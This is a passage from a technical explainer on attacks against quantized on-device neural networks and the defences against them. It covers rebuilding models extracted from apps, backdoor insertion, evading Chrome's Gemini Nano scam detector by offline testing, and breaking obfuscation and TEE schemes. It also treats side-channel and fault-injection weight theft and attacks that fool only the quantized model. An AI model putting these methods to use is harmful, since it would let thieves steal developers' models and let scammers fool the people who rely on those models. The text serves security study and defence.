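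Converting the integers back to real numbers was the difficult step, because the compiled code mixes integer arithmetic with scaling factors. The researchers had to estimate the real-valued weights by training on a small amount of data. Someone who only wants to use the model could still run the program as it is.

### Rebuilding a model with slopes

An attacker who wants to make adversarial examples needs the gradients of the model's output, but a .tflite file does not provide them, and Google's mobile software computes only the output itself. The quantized model's integer operations are a second obstacle, because the usual training libraries cannot compute gradients for 8-bit integers.

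In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied how to get around both problems. They searched 173,905 apps published on Google Play in 2021 and 2022 and extracted 244 .tflite models. They first tried existing conversion tools, which translate a model into ONNX, a format for exchanging networks between programs, and then into PyTorch, a library that can compute slopes. These tools worked for only 16 of the 244 models.

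Quantization was one of the main causes of failure. When the tools translated an integer model, they added operations to convert between integers and real numbers, and PyTorch could not compute gradients through these operations. Other models contained operations that exist only in Google's mobile format, or passed the wrong inputs to a layer after translation.

The researchers' own tool, REOM, removes the extra operations, replaces the incompatible ones with equivalents and corrects the inputs. It converted 226 of the 244 models (92.6 per cent). In most cases the rebuilt model's outputs differed from the original's by less than 0.001 on a normalised scale. Removing the rounding also restores useful gradients, much as the straight-through estimator does, so gradient masking offers no protection once the attacker has the file.

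Attacks using the rebuilt models succeeded 89 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for earlier attacks that used surrogates, and the changes to the input were a hundred times smaller. Zhou and colleagues conclude that earlier studies underestimated the danger to models on phones. The size of the improvement depends on how poor the surrogates were. Costa and Pinto's transfer tests had already shown that an attacker with the full-precision original can fool an 8-bit version on most images. A rebuilt model is about as close to the target as that original, and the attacker can make it from the app alone.

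### Tampering with the copy

An attacker who can compute a model's gradients can also train it further and change what it does. *Stealthy Backdoor Attack to Real-world Models in Android Apps* (2025) describes an attack that extracts models from apps, converts them into a trainable form and trains them to react to a pattern that differs for each image and is too faint to see. Huang and colleagues' survey of mobile AI reports another attack on phone models, TYPHON, which rebuilds a version of the model whose weights it can overwrite, then calculates harmful values for some of them without any training.

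Some attacks, such as DeepPayload from 2021, don't need a rebuilt model. DeepPayload adds a small branch to the network that checks each input for a trigger and changes the output when it finds one. It worked on 54 of 116 Android apps, according to Tsiatsikas and colleagues.

All these attacks alter the attacker's own copy of the app. To harm someone else, the attacker has to get the altered app onto that person's phone, for example through an unofficial app store. Adversarial examples are limited in a similar way, because the attacker has to control what the victim's camera or microphone picks up. Huang and colleagues consider this a strong assumption, since the phone's owner normally decides where to point the camera. The main exception is an app that checks its own user, such as one that verifies a customer's face or identity card, because the attacker is then the one holding the camera.

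### The language model in Chrome

Anyone with a suitable computer can get a much larger model through Google's Chrome browser. Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025, updated November 2026) explains that the browser downloads a version of Gemini Nano when a website or feature first needs it. Chrome tests the speed of the graphics processor and chooses a version with, for example, 4 billion or 2 billion weights. It replaces the whole file with each update and deletes it if the disk gets too full.

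TrendAI's *The Browser Is Now an AI Runtime*, a security company's analysis, gives the download size as 4.27 GB. The website Android Authority reports that Google has confirmed a size of about 4 GB and that the main file is named weights.bin.

The file's size is not enough to determine the precision of its weights. If the file held exactly 4 billion weights, it would have about 8.5 bits for each, but it could also contain large vocabulary tables, which take up more than half the space in one phone version of Google's related Gemma 4. According to the security firm Mint Security, the first Gemini Nano, from 2023, had 4-bit weights, but the version Chrome installs today may differ.

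*Security Guidelines for LLMs and other large models in Chrome*, from Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is based, do not try to keep the weights secret, stating that preventing users from seeing the weights or the predictions is "not feasible" on users' own devices. A website that uses the model, unlike the computer's owner, has no access to the model file and can only send prompts and read the replies.

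The guidelines instead aim to limit what an attacker can do with knowledge of the model. They require developers to assume that anyone who controls part of the input can control the entire output, and to treat that output as untrusted. Chrome also uses Gemini Nano to detect scams, so a scammer with a copy of the model could test versions of a web page on their own computer until the model stopped recognising the scam. That page would probably evade detection on every computer with the same version of the model. Google can respond by changing the model, since Chrome checks for updates whenever it starts.

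### Encryption and keys

Encrypting a model file adds little overhead. Nayan and colleagues found that decrypting a 1 MB file with AES, the standard encryption method, took 0.02 seconds on Google's Pixel 6. They suggest that developers often leave models unprotected because the available tools work only with one supplier's products or one model format.

The key is a weak point because the app needs it to decrypt the model. Some developers ship the key inside the app package, where an attacker can find it. Others encrypt the file several times, but Sun and colleagues also found such models decrypted in memory.

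A related defence ties the model to its app. MMGuard changes some layers so that they compute correctly only with a key derived from the app's digital signature, and it blocks start-up if someone has altered the model. A stolen copy produces useless output in any other app. Huang and colleagues report that the check adds 449 milliseconds to start-up time on average and that MMGuard could automatically protect 37 of 43 apps. But the check runs on the attacker's phone, so an attacker who reverse-engineers the app can watch or remove it.

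### Disguising the weights

Obfuscation keeps the model working but makes it hard to understand. A simple version renames the layers, adds useless ones and hides the weights inside custom operations. This makes automatic tools such as REOM fail, but the phone still has to compute the right answer, so the real calculation takes place somewhere in memory. DynaMO, a more elaborate version, splits the weights between pairs of operations that give the correct result only together. It reduced the share of weights that an attacker could extract from 99 to 53 per cent but increased memory use by 28 per cent, a large increase for a device that needed quantization to save memory.

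Other schemes combine obfuscation with a trusted execution environment (TEE). The TEE is usually too small and slow to run a whole language model, so it sends the large multiplications to the phone's fast but unprotected processors. To keep the weights W secret, it obfuscates them as W̃. These processors multiply the input X by W̃, and the TEE uses a secret to turn XW̃ into the correct result, XW. Reversing the obfuscation has to take much less work than the multiplication, which rules out the strongest forms of obfuscation.

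Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *TZ-LLM* that most of these schemes do not work with quantized models. One likely reason is that a disguise adds or multiplies by numbers that do not fit the small range of integers these models use. TSQP, a scheme from 2025, uses quantization for protection by keeping the scales inside the TEE, so the rest of the phone can access only the integers.

An attacker can still learn a lot from the integers alone. In the two-weight classifier, they are 38 and −66 at 8 bits. Without the scale, an attacker cannot compute the score but can still find the boundary, b = 0.576a, because it depends only on the ratio of the two integers. The missing scales matter more in a larger network, because each neuron may have a different scale and the next layer adds their outputs together. TSQP also alters the visible numbers to make the model harder to steal.

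Zhou, Li and colleagues showed in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (September 2026) that TSQP and several similar schemes share a weakness. The schemes combine four basic disguises: reordering the neurons, multiplying each neuron's weights by a secret number, adding secret numbers to a few weights, and adding a secret matrix with a simple structure. None of these disguises fully hides the direction of a neuron's weights, meaning their sizes relative to one another. If a neuron has the weights 0.30 and −0.52 and the TEE multiplies both by 3, the attacker sees 0.90 and −1.56, which have the same ratio.

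The attack, called Collapse, works because developers usually start from a public model and train it further on private data. The private model's directions stay close to the public one's, so the attacker can match the disguised neurons to the public ones. The TEE changes the disguise from time to time, so the attacker records several versions and compares them to remove much of the added noise. The attacker then trains the recovered model on a small set of the target's answers, typically less than 1 per cent of the size of the original training set.

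In tests on four language and image models with up to 1.5 billion weights, Collapse produced accurate surrogates of models protected by the earlier schemes. The researchers also propose a stronger disguise that mixes different neurons' weights, which reduced the surrogates' average accuracy to the level an attacker could reach by only querying the model. But they tested it only against the existing version of Collapse, not one adapted to the new disguise, and they do not claim that it is secure against every attack.

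A developer who trains a model from scratch and never publishes a related model would be less exposed to Collapse, because the attacker would have no public model to compare it with. Few app developers can afford to train a language model this way.

### Watermarks after another round of rounding

A watermark can help a developer prove that a model was stolen, though it does not prevent the theft. The developer changes the model so that it gives unusual answers to a few secret inputs, and later tries these inputs on a suspicious app. *THEMIS* (2025) adds such a watermark to models that are already in apps. Like TYPHON, it rebuilds a writable version of the model and calculates the new weights without training.

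Huang and colleagues report that THEMIS could mark the models in 327 of 403 Google Play apps, and that the marks worked more than 80 per cent of the time. When the tool had no labelled data, the models' accuracy on ordinary inputs fell by up to 12.8 percentage points. A developer who has the training data could probably do better by adding the mark before release.

Someone who copies the file unchanged also copies the watermark. A stolen copy is harder to identify if the thief converts it to another format or quantizes it again. Huang and colleagues warn that conversion can change the answers that identify a model, but they do not report testing requantization.

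A watermark made of small weight changes is clearly at risk when the model is rounded to 4 bits. If weights are scaled to between -1 and 1, one step is 1/127 in an 8-bit model and 1/7 in a 4-bit model, so only about one in 18 single-step changes to the 8-bit weights moves a weight to a different 4-bit value. The same effect brought back text that language models had been made to forget. A watermark could still survive if it depends on many weights whose changes add up, or if the model gives the secret answers by a wide margin. A developer can test this before release by rounding the marked model to 4 bits and trying the secret inputs again.

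### Running the whole model in a protected environment

Running the entire model inside a TEE avoids the need to disguise any of it. Wang and colleagues built such a system for language models using TrustZone, an Arm chip feature that separates a small protected area from the phone's normal operating system. The model is stored encrypted, and only software in the protected area can decrypt it.

Memory is the main difficulty. Llama 3 with 8 billion weights takes about 8 GB at 8 bits and would take twice as much at 16, so quantization helps the defender. But even 8 GB is too much to reserve permanently on a phone. If the system instead frees the memory when the user asks a question, the preparation adds 11.6 seconds before the first token. Starting the software takes 2.3 seconds, clearing a continuous block of memory takes up to 4.2, and decrypting the weights takes 0.9. Reading the weights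 from storage takes much of the remaining time.

TZ-LLM shortens the wait by computing with a language model's first layers while it loads and decrypts the rest, which is possible because the model always uses its layers in the same order. It also lets the protected area use the chip's AI accelerator, which processed prompts 12.5 times as fast as the ordinary processor. The accelerator's full driver has about 60,000 lines of code, any of which could contain a security flaw, so the researchers put only about 1,000 lines inside the protected area and left the rest outside.

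TZ-LLM took 5 to 28 per cent longer to produce the first token than an unprotected system that loads its weights in the same overlapping way, and it generated later tokens 1 to 5 per cent more slowly. These slowdowns are modest, though the tests ran on a single-board computer rather than a phone. App developers also cannot simply switch such protection on. Huang and colleagues point out that mobile systems have no widely used software for running models in a TEE, and that such software would have to support many model formats and processors.

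Even with this protection, an attacker can copy the model's behaviour through queries, because the answers have to leave the protected area. Wang and colleagues exclude physical attacks, including those that use measuring equipment, partly because TrustZone does not encrypt the memory chips.

In October 2026, Google announced AISeal, a protected environment for AI on Android. Its stated purpose is to protect the user's data, not the developer's model. *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) describes it as a vault for personal information such as emails, messages and calendar entries. AISeal runs in a virtual machine, a separate software environment that the chip isolates from the rest of the phone, so the data should stay secret even if an attacker takes over Android. An assistant could search the data and write a summary inside the vault, and only the finished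 answer would leave it.

TZ-LLM protects a company's model from the phone's owner, while AISeal protects the owner from malicious software. Ang and Jiang describe running language models inside the vault as a future addition. That could also make the weights harder to copy from memory, and ASGARD, a research system, already uses virtual machines on phones for this purpose. But a model in the vault would stay secret only if Google also encrypted the file in storage and kept the key from the phone's owner.

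## Reading and corrupting weights with physical access

Encrypting a model file, or running the model in a trusted execution environment, keeps the weights from someone who controls only the device's software. But the chip still computes with the weights, and its power use and radio emissions vary with the numbers it handles. Someone with physical access to the device can work out the weights by recording these side channels, or change the weights by disturbing the memory. Quantization probably makes weights easier to read. It limits the damage from random errors, but an attacker who chooses which bits to change can still ruin a quantized network.

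### Guessing a weight from power use

The standard method, correlation power analysis, comes from attacks on encryption chips. It needs a rule for predicting a chip's power use from the data it processes. One common rule is that the chip uses more power when the number it processes has more ones in binary, a count called the Hamming weight. Another uses the Hamming distance, the number of bits that change when a new number overwrites an old one.

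Suppose a device stores a weight as 38, and the attacker knows the activations that the chip multiplies by it. For activations of 5, 7, 11 and 13, the products are 190, 266, 418 and 494, which contain 6, 3, 4 and 7 ones in binary. The attacker does not know the weight, so they count the ones for each of the 256 values an 8-bit weight can have and use the counts to predict the chip's power use. A weight of 39, for example, would give 4, 3, 6 and 8 ones. If the measured power is 6.2, 3.1, 3.9 and 7.3 in some unit, its correlation is 0.998 with the prediction for 38 and 0.64 with the one for 39. The attacker keeps the value with the highest correlation and moves on to the next weight.

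Real measurements are much noisier, so the attacker records many runs with different inputs. Each recording is called a trace. As in query attacks, the attacker recovers the weights layer by layer, using those already recovered to calculate each layer's activations.

In *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models*, Jap, Breier and colleagues (2024) tried this method on an 8-bit version of GoogleNet, an image classifier with about 6.8 million parameters. OpenVINO is a toolkit for running networks on small devices, mostly with Intel chips. Each attack used 100,000 simulated power traces rather than measured ones. The copied network classified 61.4 per cent of ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 62.4 per cent for the original.

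That result depended on the attacker's assumption that every bit contributes equally to power use, which was nearly true in this simulation. When the contributions varied more, the copy was right only 0.1 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Errors in the biases, the constants that neurons add to their sums, probably caused this. The average error in the biases rose from 0.19 to about 26,000, so they must have far more than 256 possible values, while the average error in the weights fell from 1.86 to 1.04.

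Even in the favourable case, the attack found the exact value of only 81 per cent of weights, possibly because some weights give products with the same number of ones. Multiplying by 38 instead of 19 doubles the product, which shifts its binary digits one place to the left without changing how many are ones. The four activations above give 6, 3, 4 and 7 ones for either weight. An attacker can often use the running total to distinguish such weights. If the earlier sum is 100, for example, adding 95 gives a total with four ones, while adding 190 gives a total with three.

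### From one weight to a whole network

Qaiss and colleagues simulated attacks on whole trained networks that used 16-bit floating-point numbers. They first gave the attacker noise-free measurements. Under these conditions, fewer than ten traces reveal an AES encryption key. Copying an eight-layer CIFAR-10 classifier took 5,000 traces, and even 150,000 did not recover every weight exactly. Copying VGG-11 took 20,000 traces. The attack failed on ResNet-18, which has 21 layers, even with 200,000 traces, in a run that cost over $5,000 in computing time. VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have similar numbers of weights here, 9.7 and 11 million, so depth seems to matter more than size.

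Rounding is one of the two main causes the researchers identify. Neighbouring 16-bit floating-point numbers are about 0.0002 apart near 0.30, but about 0.008 apart near 8. If the running total is 8 and the next activation is 1, the neighbouring weights 0.3000 and 0.3003 therefore both produce a total of 8.297, and an attacker cannot use the trace to distinguish them. Neighbouring candidates gave the same total on about half of the inputs for the second weight in a filter, and on almost all inputs for weights late in a long filter.

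The other cause is the low variety of the data in deep layers. Correlation analysis needs activations that differ from run to run, but a classifier gradually discards the details that distinguish one picture from another. Some activations are always zero, so the weights they multiply do not affect the measurements. Ordinary photographs worked better than random noise as inputs because they produced more variety in deep layers. Because a filter processes many parts of an image, the researchers could also choose the part with the most varied activations for each weight. They then needed only 40,000 traces to copy VGG-11, while the attack that always used the same part failed.

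Noise made the attack much harder. The researchers estimated a realistic noise level from BarraCUDA, an earlier attack on a small Nvidia graphics processor. At this level, the attack used 12.24 million traces and recovered only 34 per cent of the weights in the first layer of EfficientNet-B0, and less than 2 per cent in the second. An attacker could collect that many traces in a day and a half from a device that handles 100 images a second, but the result would be of little use.

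However, an attacker does not need a perfect copy. In the noise-free simulation, adversarial examples made on the 5,000-trace copy of the small classifier fooled the target about as often as examples made on the target itself. Rounding and ReLU steps also remove many small errors before they reach the output. Even recovering only the first few layers helps, because the attacker can keep those layers and train the rest on less data than a new surrogate would need.

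### What changes with integer arithmetic

Qaiss and colleagues suggest that integer networks may be easier to attack but leave the question to future work. The arithmetic supports their suggestion. A 32-bit integer total is exact, so neighbouring weights always produce different totals unless the activation is zero. For example, if the running total is 1,000 and the activation is 100, a weight of 38 gives 4,800 and a weight of 39 gives 4,900. The search is also shorter, because an 8-bit weight has 256 candidates, while the range Qaiss and colleagues considered, about −5 to 5, contains about 35,000 different 16-bit floating-point numbers.

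Integers should also make it easier to find a weight's sign. Changing the sign of a floating-point number changes only one bit, and Qaiss and colleagues found that a filter and its negative left almost identical traces when all activations were zero or positive. In the usual format for signed integers, 38 has three ones among its 32 bits and −38 has 29. If power use depends on the number of ones, the two are easy to tell apart. The advantage is smaller if power use depends on the number of changed bits, because most of the leading ones stay the same when one negative total replaces another.

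Noise and the low variety of deep activations remain, and rounding them to 8 bits may reduce the variety further. These are inferences from the arithmetic, as none of the experiments here compares the same network in both formats.

In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) recorded the radio emissions of an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for devices such as robots, while it ran a two-layer network with 8-bit weights. From these recordings, or traces, they recovered all 288 weights in the first layer. The paper gives two figures for the average number of traces needed, 100,000 and 300,000, both fewer than the millions BarraCUDA needed.

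The improvement may come more from the method than from the number format. The chip multiplies the same weight by 16 different inputs at once, and the researchers added up the predicted power use of all 16 multiplications. When they also combined three such groups from different moments in each trace, they needed only about 10,000 traces to recover one of the weights.

The experiment also shows that counting 256 candidates per weight can understate the search an attacker faces. The chip added four products before storing the result, so each stored number depended on four unknown weights, which have about 4.3 billion possible combinations. Horvath and colleagues set three of the four inputs to zero so that they could attack one weight at a time. An attacker can do this in the first layer, but less easily in deeper ones. Accelerators that add many products at once may therefore give 8-bit networks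 some protection. Horvath and colleagues say that extracting a full model is still a challenge.

In a separate experiment, the researchers placed an antenna one metre from a desktop graphics card, behind glass, while the card ran a language model with 16-bit weights. They assumed the attacker already knew seven of every eight weights, and tried to find the eighth among about 5,000 candidates. After 2 million traces, the right value ranked first, fifth and twelfth in three tests. The researchers do not consider this attack practical yet.

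### Learning weights from faults

An attacker can also learn a weight by disturbing it. Suppose a fault forces one stored bit to 1. This changes the weight only if the bit was 0, and the network's answer may then change too. A changed answer is therefore evidence that the bit was 0. An unchanged answer is weaker evidence that it was already 1, because changing the weight may not affect the answer for that input, so the attacker has to try several inputs.

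Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026) report in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection* that Hector and colleagues used laser faults to extract weights from a 32-bit microcontroller. Lasers are precise, but the attacker has to open the chip's package and use specialized laboratory equipment. Mun and colleagues instead used electromagnetic pulses to recover weights and biases from a network's output layer on an 8-bit microcontroller.

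An older attack, SNIFF, flips the sign of an activation. If this turns x into −x, the neuron's sum changes by 2wx, and an attacker who knows x can calculate the weight w. *The Weight of a Bit* (Breier, Kučerák and Hou, 2026) reports errors below 10⁻¹³ for this method with 32-bit and 64-bit numbers. But rounding the output to 8 bits would hide most of that precision, as it does in attacks that rely on queries alone.

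### Completing a surrogate from leaked bits

*DeepSteal*, by Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, describes an attack that combines partly leaked weights with training. The attack does not require physical access, but the attacker must run a program on the same machine as the model. It uses Rowhammer, a weakness of memory chips in which rapid, repeated access to one row of memory can flip bits in a neighbouring row. Whether a bit flips depends on the bits directly above and below it, so an attacker can place their own data next to the model's and infer the model's bits from the flips in their own.

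Each leaked bit narrows a weight's range, provided the attacker has the higher bits too. An 8-bit weight of 38 is 00100110 in binary. The top bit, 0, shows that the weight is between 0 and 127. The second narrows this to between 0 and 63, and the third to between 32 and 63. The attacker then trains a surrogate to minimize

L = CE + λ × Σ |W − W_mid|

where CE is the usual cross-entropy, W is a weight of the surrogate, W_mid is the middle of the range its leaked bits allow, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Fully leaked weights stay fixed, and completely unknown ones train freely.

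Rakin and colleagues tested the attack on a desktop computer running 8-bit CIFAR-10 classifiers. After 10 to 12 days, they had recovered about 90 per cent of the top bits of ResNet-18's weights and the complete value of more than half of the weights. A surrogate trained using the recovered bits was 89 to 90 per cent accurate, compared with 93.2 per cent for the target. A surrogate trained with knowledge of the structure alone reached 73.2 per cent. For both surrogates, the attacker had at most a tenth of the labelled training data. Adversarial examples made with the first surrogate cut the target's accuracy to below 2 per cent, while those made with the structure-only surrogate cut it to 61 per cent.

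For this network, the top bits alone worked as well as all the leaked bits, so the attacker could learn a great deal from each weight's sign. Quantization also makes the rest of the weight easier to steal. To know the sign of a 32-bit floating-point weight and its size to within a factor of two, an attacker needs the sign bit and eight exponent bits, while an 8-bit weight has only eight bits in total.

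Someone who can copy the model file has no reason to spend ten days on this attack. It would be more useful in a malicious app on a phone where the file is encrypted but the decrypted weights sit in ordinary memory. Rakin and colleagues did not test the attack on a phone. They point out that encrypting the memory itself would stop it, because the leaked bits would be meaningless.

### Hiding the weights from measurement

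Masking, a defence borrowed from encryption chips, splits each secret number into random parts. To hide a weight of 38, a chip could draw the random number 201 and compute separately with 201 and 93, which add up to 38 in 8-bit arithmetic that wraps around at 256. Neither part reveals anything about the weight on its own. The chip draws new parts for every run, so the power used to process either one no longer depends on the weight.

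Masking, which splits each value into random parts, suits integer networks particularly well because the parts always add up exactly, while floating-point rounding could introduce errors. Jap and colleagues describe a masked design for networks with 1-bit weights that showed no simple leakage in up to a million traces. But masking usually requires new hardware. According to Horvath and colleagues, metal shielding would block emissions at a distance. It is harder to use against someone who has the device in hand.

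Google's Edge TPU, which runs only 8-bit models, is harder to attack because its hardware is fixed. An earlier attack on this chip, TPUXtract, recovers the settings of a network's layers, such as their type and size, which an attacker needs before attacking the weights. In the 2026 version of *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues list attacks on weights only for other hardware, including microcontrollers, Nvidia's small graphics processors and accelerators with a similar design.

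Kurian and colleagues protect the Edge TPU by changing the model. They train several versions of each layer that work together in any combination but have different weights, and the device picks one version at random for each run. They tested the defence by recording traces for one fixed input and for many random ones, and computing

t = (μ_f − μ_r) / √(σ_f²/N_f + σ_r²/N_r)

where μ is the average signal, σ² its variance and N the number of traces for the fixed (f) and random (r) inputs. By convention, a score above 4.5 means that the device leaks information. With two versions of each layer in a small digit classifier, the peak score fell from 312 to 101 in the second layer but only from 155 to 152 in the first.

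With eight very different versions, the peaks fell to 42 in the first layer and slightly above 4.5 in the second. The improvement is smaller than it looks, because this test used 20,000 traces instead of 100,000 and the score grows with the square root of the number of traces. With 100,000 traces, a score of 42 would become about 94. The protection also slowed an EfficientNet classifier with three versions of its first two layers from 20 to 62 milliseconds per image, although its accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points.

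The score measures how clearly the signal depends on the input, not whether an attacker can recover the weights. Kurian and colleagues did not try to extract the weights from a protected model. By a standard rule for correlation attacks, an attacker needs about four times as many traces when the correlation is halved, so two versions may only delay the theft. The attacker also needs only one version of each layer, since any combination of versions works. In convolutional layers, the chip computes every version on each run and changes only the order, so each trace still contains them all.

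### What one flipped bit can do

An attacker can ruin a network by changing its stored weights, and the damage depends heavily on the number format. A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its size, and a fraction that sets its digits. In 32-bit format, 0.5 has a stored exponent of 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top bit of the exponent turns it into 254, and the number becomes 2¹²⁷, or about 1.7 × 10³⁸. An 8-bit integer has no exponent, so flipping one bit changes it by at most 128 steps, which changes the weight by about 1 if the scale is 1/127.

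The table shows how a weight of 0.5 changes in five formats when its most harmful bit flips. Rounding gives the integer formats a slightly different starting value, and the 4-bit scale is 1/7.

| Format | Stored value | Value after the flip |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 0.5 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| bfloat16 | 0.5 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |
| 16-bit floating point (FP16) | 0.5 | 32,768 |
| 8-bit integer | 0.504 | −0.504 |
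| 4-bit integer | 0.571 | −0.571 |

Published attacks show the same contrast. Breier and colleagues cite work by Hong and colleagues in which flipping one particular bit in a 32-bit network reduced its accuracy by more than 90 per cent. Another team needed about 13 flips to bring networks with 4-bit to 8-bit weights close to zero accuracy. Quantization thus makes the attack harder, but 13 bits is still very few. At 8 bits per weight, ResNet-18 has about 88 million bits, so 13 flips would change roughly one bit in seven million.

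The attacker has to choose those bits carefully and flip exactly those. In the computer that Rakin and colleagues used for DeepSteal, only 0.017 per cent of memory cells could flip at all, so a chosen bit would usually be in a cell that could not flip, unless the attacker managed to move the model elsewhere in memory.

The limit on damage also does not apply to the scales. If a file stores the scale for a group of weights, say 1/127, as an FP16 number, flipping the top exponent bit multiplies the scale, and therefore every weight in the group, by 65,536. In a group of 128 4-bit weights, that bit is only one of 528, so a random fault would rarely hit it, but an attacker who can choose which bit to flip would have good reason to target it first.

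### One electromagnetic pulse, four number formats

In February 2026, Breier and colleagues published a comparison of how electromagnetic faults affect different number formats. They stored the weights of four ImageNet classifiers in 32-bit, 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit form and loaded them in blocks into a 4 MB memory chip on a test board. They hit the chip with one electromagnetic pulse, read the damaged weights back and ran the network on an ordinary graphics card.

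A pulse changed millions of bits, so this test provides little evidence about precise attacks. The floating-point networks lost almost all their accuracy after one pulse, while the integer networks generally did much better. The 8-bit VGG-11 showed no visible loss, classifying about 70 per cent of images correctly after the attack and 68.2 per cent before it.

| Format | Weights in a 4 MB block | Bits changed | Weights turned into NaN |
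|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 1 million | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 16-bit floating point | 2 million | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| 8-bit integer | 4 million | 7.5% | impossible |
| 4-bit integer | 8 million | 6.2% | impossible |

NaN, short for "not a number", is a floating-point value for undefined results, such as zero divided by zero. Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so a single one can spread through the network and make its output meaningless. Other weights became enormous. In one block of ResNet-18, the weights ranged from −1.04 to 0.76 before the pulse and reached about ±3 × 10³⁸ afterwards.

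VGG-11 has about 132 million weights, so one block holds about 3 per cent of them at 8 bits and less than 1 per cent at 32 bits. The 32-bit version collapsed even though the pulse reached a smaller share of its weights, which makes the advantage of integers more convincing. But the 8-bit version kept its accuracy with at least 97 per cent of its weights intact. Smaller networks, which are more typical of edge devices, would have a larger share of their weights in the damaged block.

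The pulse also happened to cause mild faults in integer weights. It often replaced whole bytes with 11111110 or 11111111. In the signed format that Breier and colleagues describe, these bytes stand for −2 and −1, although their paper says such a byte sets an integer weight to its largest possible value. With a scale of 1/127, the weight becomes −0.016 or −0.008, which is almost the same as removing it, and networks often tolerate losing some weights. A fault that mainly flipped top bits would do more damage, as the attacks with 13 chosen flips suggest.

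A developer could give floating-point networks some of the same protection by checking the weights after loading them. If all the trained weights are between −2 and 2, the software can replace any NaN or value outside that range with zero. This would remove the most destructive errors, but not a deliberate change that stays within the range. Keeping copies of the most important weights and comparing them would catch more errors, but a microcontroller may not have enough memory for the copies.

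### Faults in the program

The number format offers little protection against faults that disrupt the program instead of the weights. Gaine and colleagues, whose work Breier and colleagues summarize, used a single electromagnetic or laser pulse to make a microcontroller skip one instruction while it ran an 8-bit classifier. The skip could change the network's output without altering any stored weights.

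There are easier ways to disable a device than causing a fault, such as cutting its power, so a fault is more useful if it makes the network give an answer the attacker chose. Hommes and colleagues achieved this with a backdoor. The attacker first trains the model to respond to the pattern of wrong activations that a specific fault produces, then gets the model onto the device, for example by tampering with the supply chain. The model works normally until the attacker causes that fault while it is classifying an image.

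Researchers demonstrated the attack on classifiers of handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 images, running on a common type of microcontroller. The input image contains no trigger, so the backdoor evaded representative detection methods that look for one. They could adapt these methods to find the backdoor, but only by making strong assumptions about the fault the attacker would use.

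## Attacks that use the difference between the original and the quantized model

Quantizing a network creates a second model whose outputs differ from the original's on some inputs, mostly those near a decision boundary. Developers often test only the original, so they can miss attacks that affect only the quantized model. An attacker with a copy of the quantized model can craft inputs that it misclassifies but the original classifies correctly. Even without access to the device, an attacker can publish a model that behaves well at first but misbehaves once someone quantizes it.

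### Inputs that fool only the device

An ordinary adversarial example made on a quantized classifier often fools the original model as well, which makes the attack easier to notice when engineers run a suspicious image through the original. Hao, Awatramani and colleagues (2022), in *A Tale of Two Models*, describe an attack called DIVA that fools the quantized model while the original still labels the image correctly. They point out that a company may have thousands of versions of one model for different devices, and usually validates and debugs only the original. Engineers who check the image on the original may therefore conclude that there was no attack.

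With a = 1, the original two-weight classifier switches from class A to class B at b = 0.577, and the 4-bit version switches at b = 0.5. Both put an input at b = 0.45 in class A. An ordinary attack might move it to b = 0.60, where both versions put it in class B. DIVA tries to move it between 0.5 and 0.577, where only the 4-bit version is wrong.

To find such gaps in a real network, DIVA changes the image in small steps, as PGD does, to maximize

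L = p_original(y) − c × p_quantized(y)

where each p is the probability that the model gives to the right class y, and c sets the balance between the two aims. The first part rewards images that the original still recognizes, and the second rewards images that the quantized model does not. In one example, the original was 100.0 per cent sure that a photo showed a pineapple and the 8-bit model 98.5 per cent, so with c = 1 the objective was 0.015. After the attack, the original still gave "pineapple" 76.1 per cent. The 8-bit model gave 79.2 per cent to "cairn", a pile of stones, which left at most 20.8 per cent for "pineapple". The objective had risen to at least 0.55.

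Hao and colleagues tested DIVA on 8-bit versions of three ImageNet classifiers, using photos that the original and quantized models both classified correctly. The attack could change each colour value by at most 8 levels. They counted an attack as a success only if the quantized model was wrong and the original model was still right. The table gives the range across the three classifiers.

| Attack | What the attacker has | Success, per cent |
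|---|---|---|
| PGD | Quantized model | 30.2–50.9 |
| DIVA | Both models | 92.3–97.0 |
| DIVA | Quantized model only | 71.1–96.2 |
| DIVA | Neither model's weights | 30.3–77.2 |

Trying not to fool the original model made the attack only slightly less successful against the quantized one. With access to both models, DIVA fooled the quantized classifier on 95.1 to 97.0 per cent of the photos, compared with 98.4 to 98.7 per cent for PGD.

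The third row describes the most realistic case, since the original model usually stays on the company's servers. To build a substitute for it, the attacker reads the weights, scales and zero points from the device, sets up a full-precision network with the same structure, and trains it to imitate the quantized model's outputs. The attacker then runs DIVA on the substitute and the quantized model together.

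This test probably made it too easy to rebuild the original models. They were public ImageNet networks that the researchers had trained a little further, and the surrogates started from the same public weights where possible. An attacker copying a privately trained network would not have that shared starting point. The quantized models had also gone through two rounds of quantization-aware training, so their differences from the originals came partly from training. Rounding alone might produce smaller differences.

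DIVA also worked on a face recognition model for 150 people, which was 99.4 per cent accurate at full precision and 99.0 per cent at 8 bits. An attacker who had both models succeeded on 98 per cent of the images. It was harder to make the model identify a face as a specific other person, and on average the attack could only narrow the wrong answer to about eight people. These tests, too, used only digital changes to the images.

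Adversarial training of the original model before quantization reduced DIVA's success rate to about 21 per cent with the attacker's best setting, compared with 10.5 per cent for PGD. A company can also run a suspicious image through the same quantized model that the device uses. Flagging every image on which the original and quantized models disagree would cause many false alarms, because the three pairs disagreed on 6 to 8 per cent of ordinary photos. A disagreement where both models are confident, as with the pineapple, would be a better warning sign, because rounding alone mostly changes uncertain answers.

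### Different models that round to the same one

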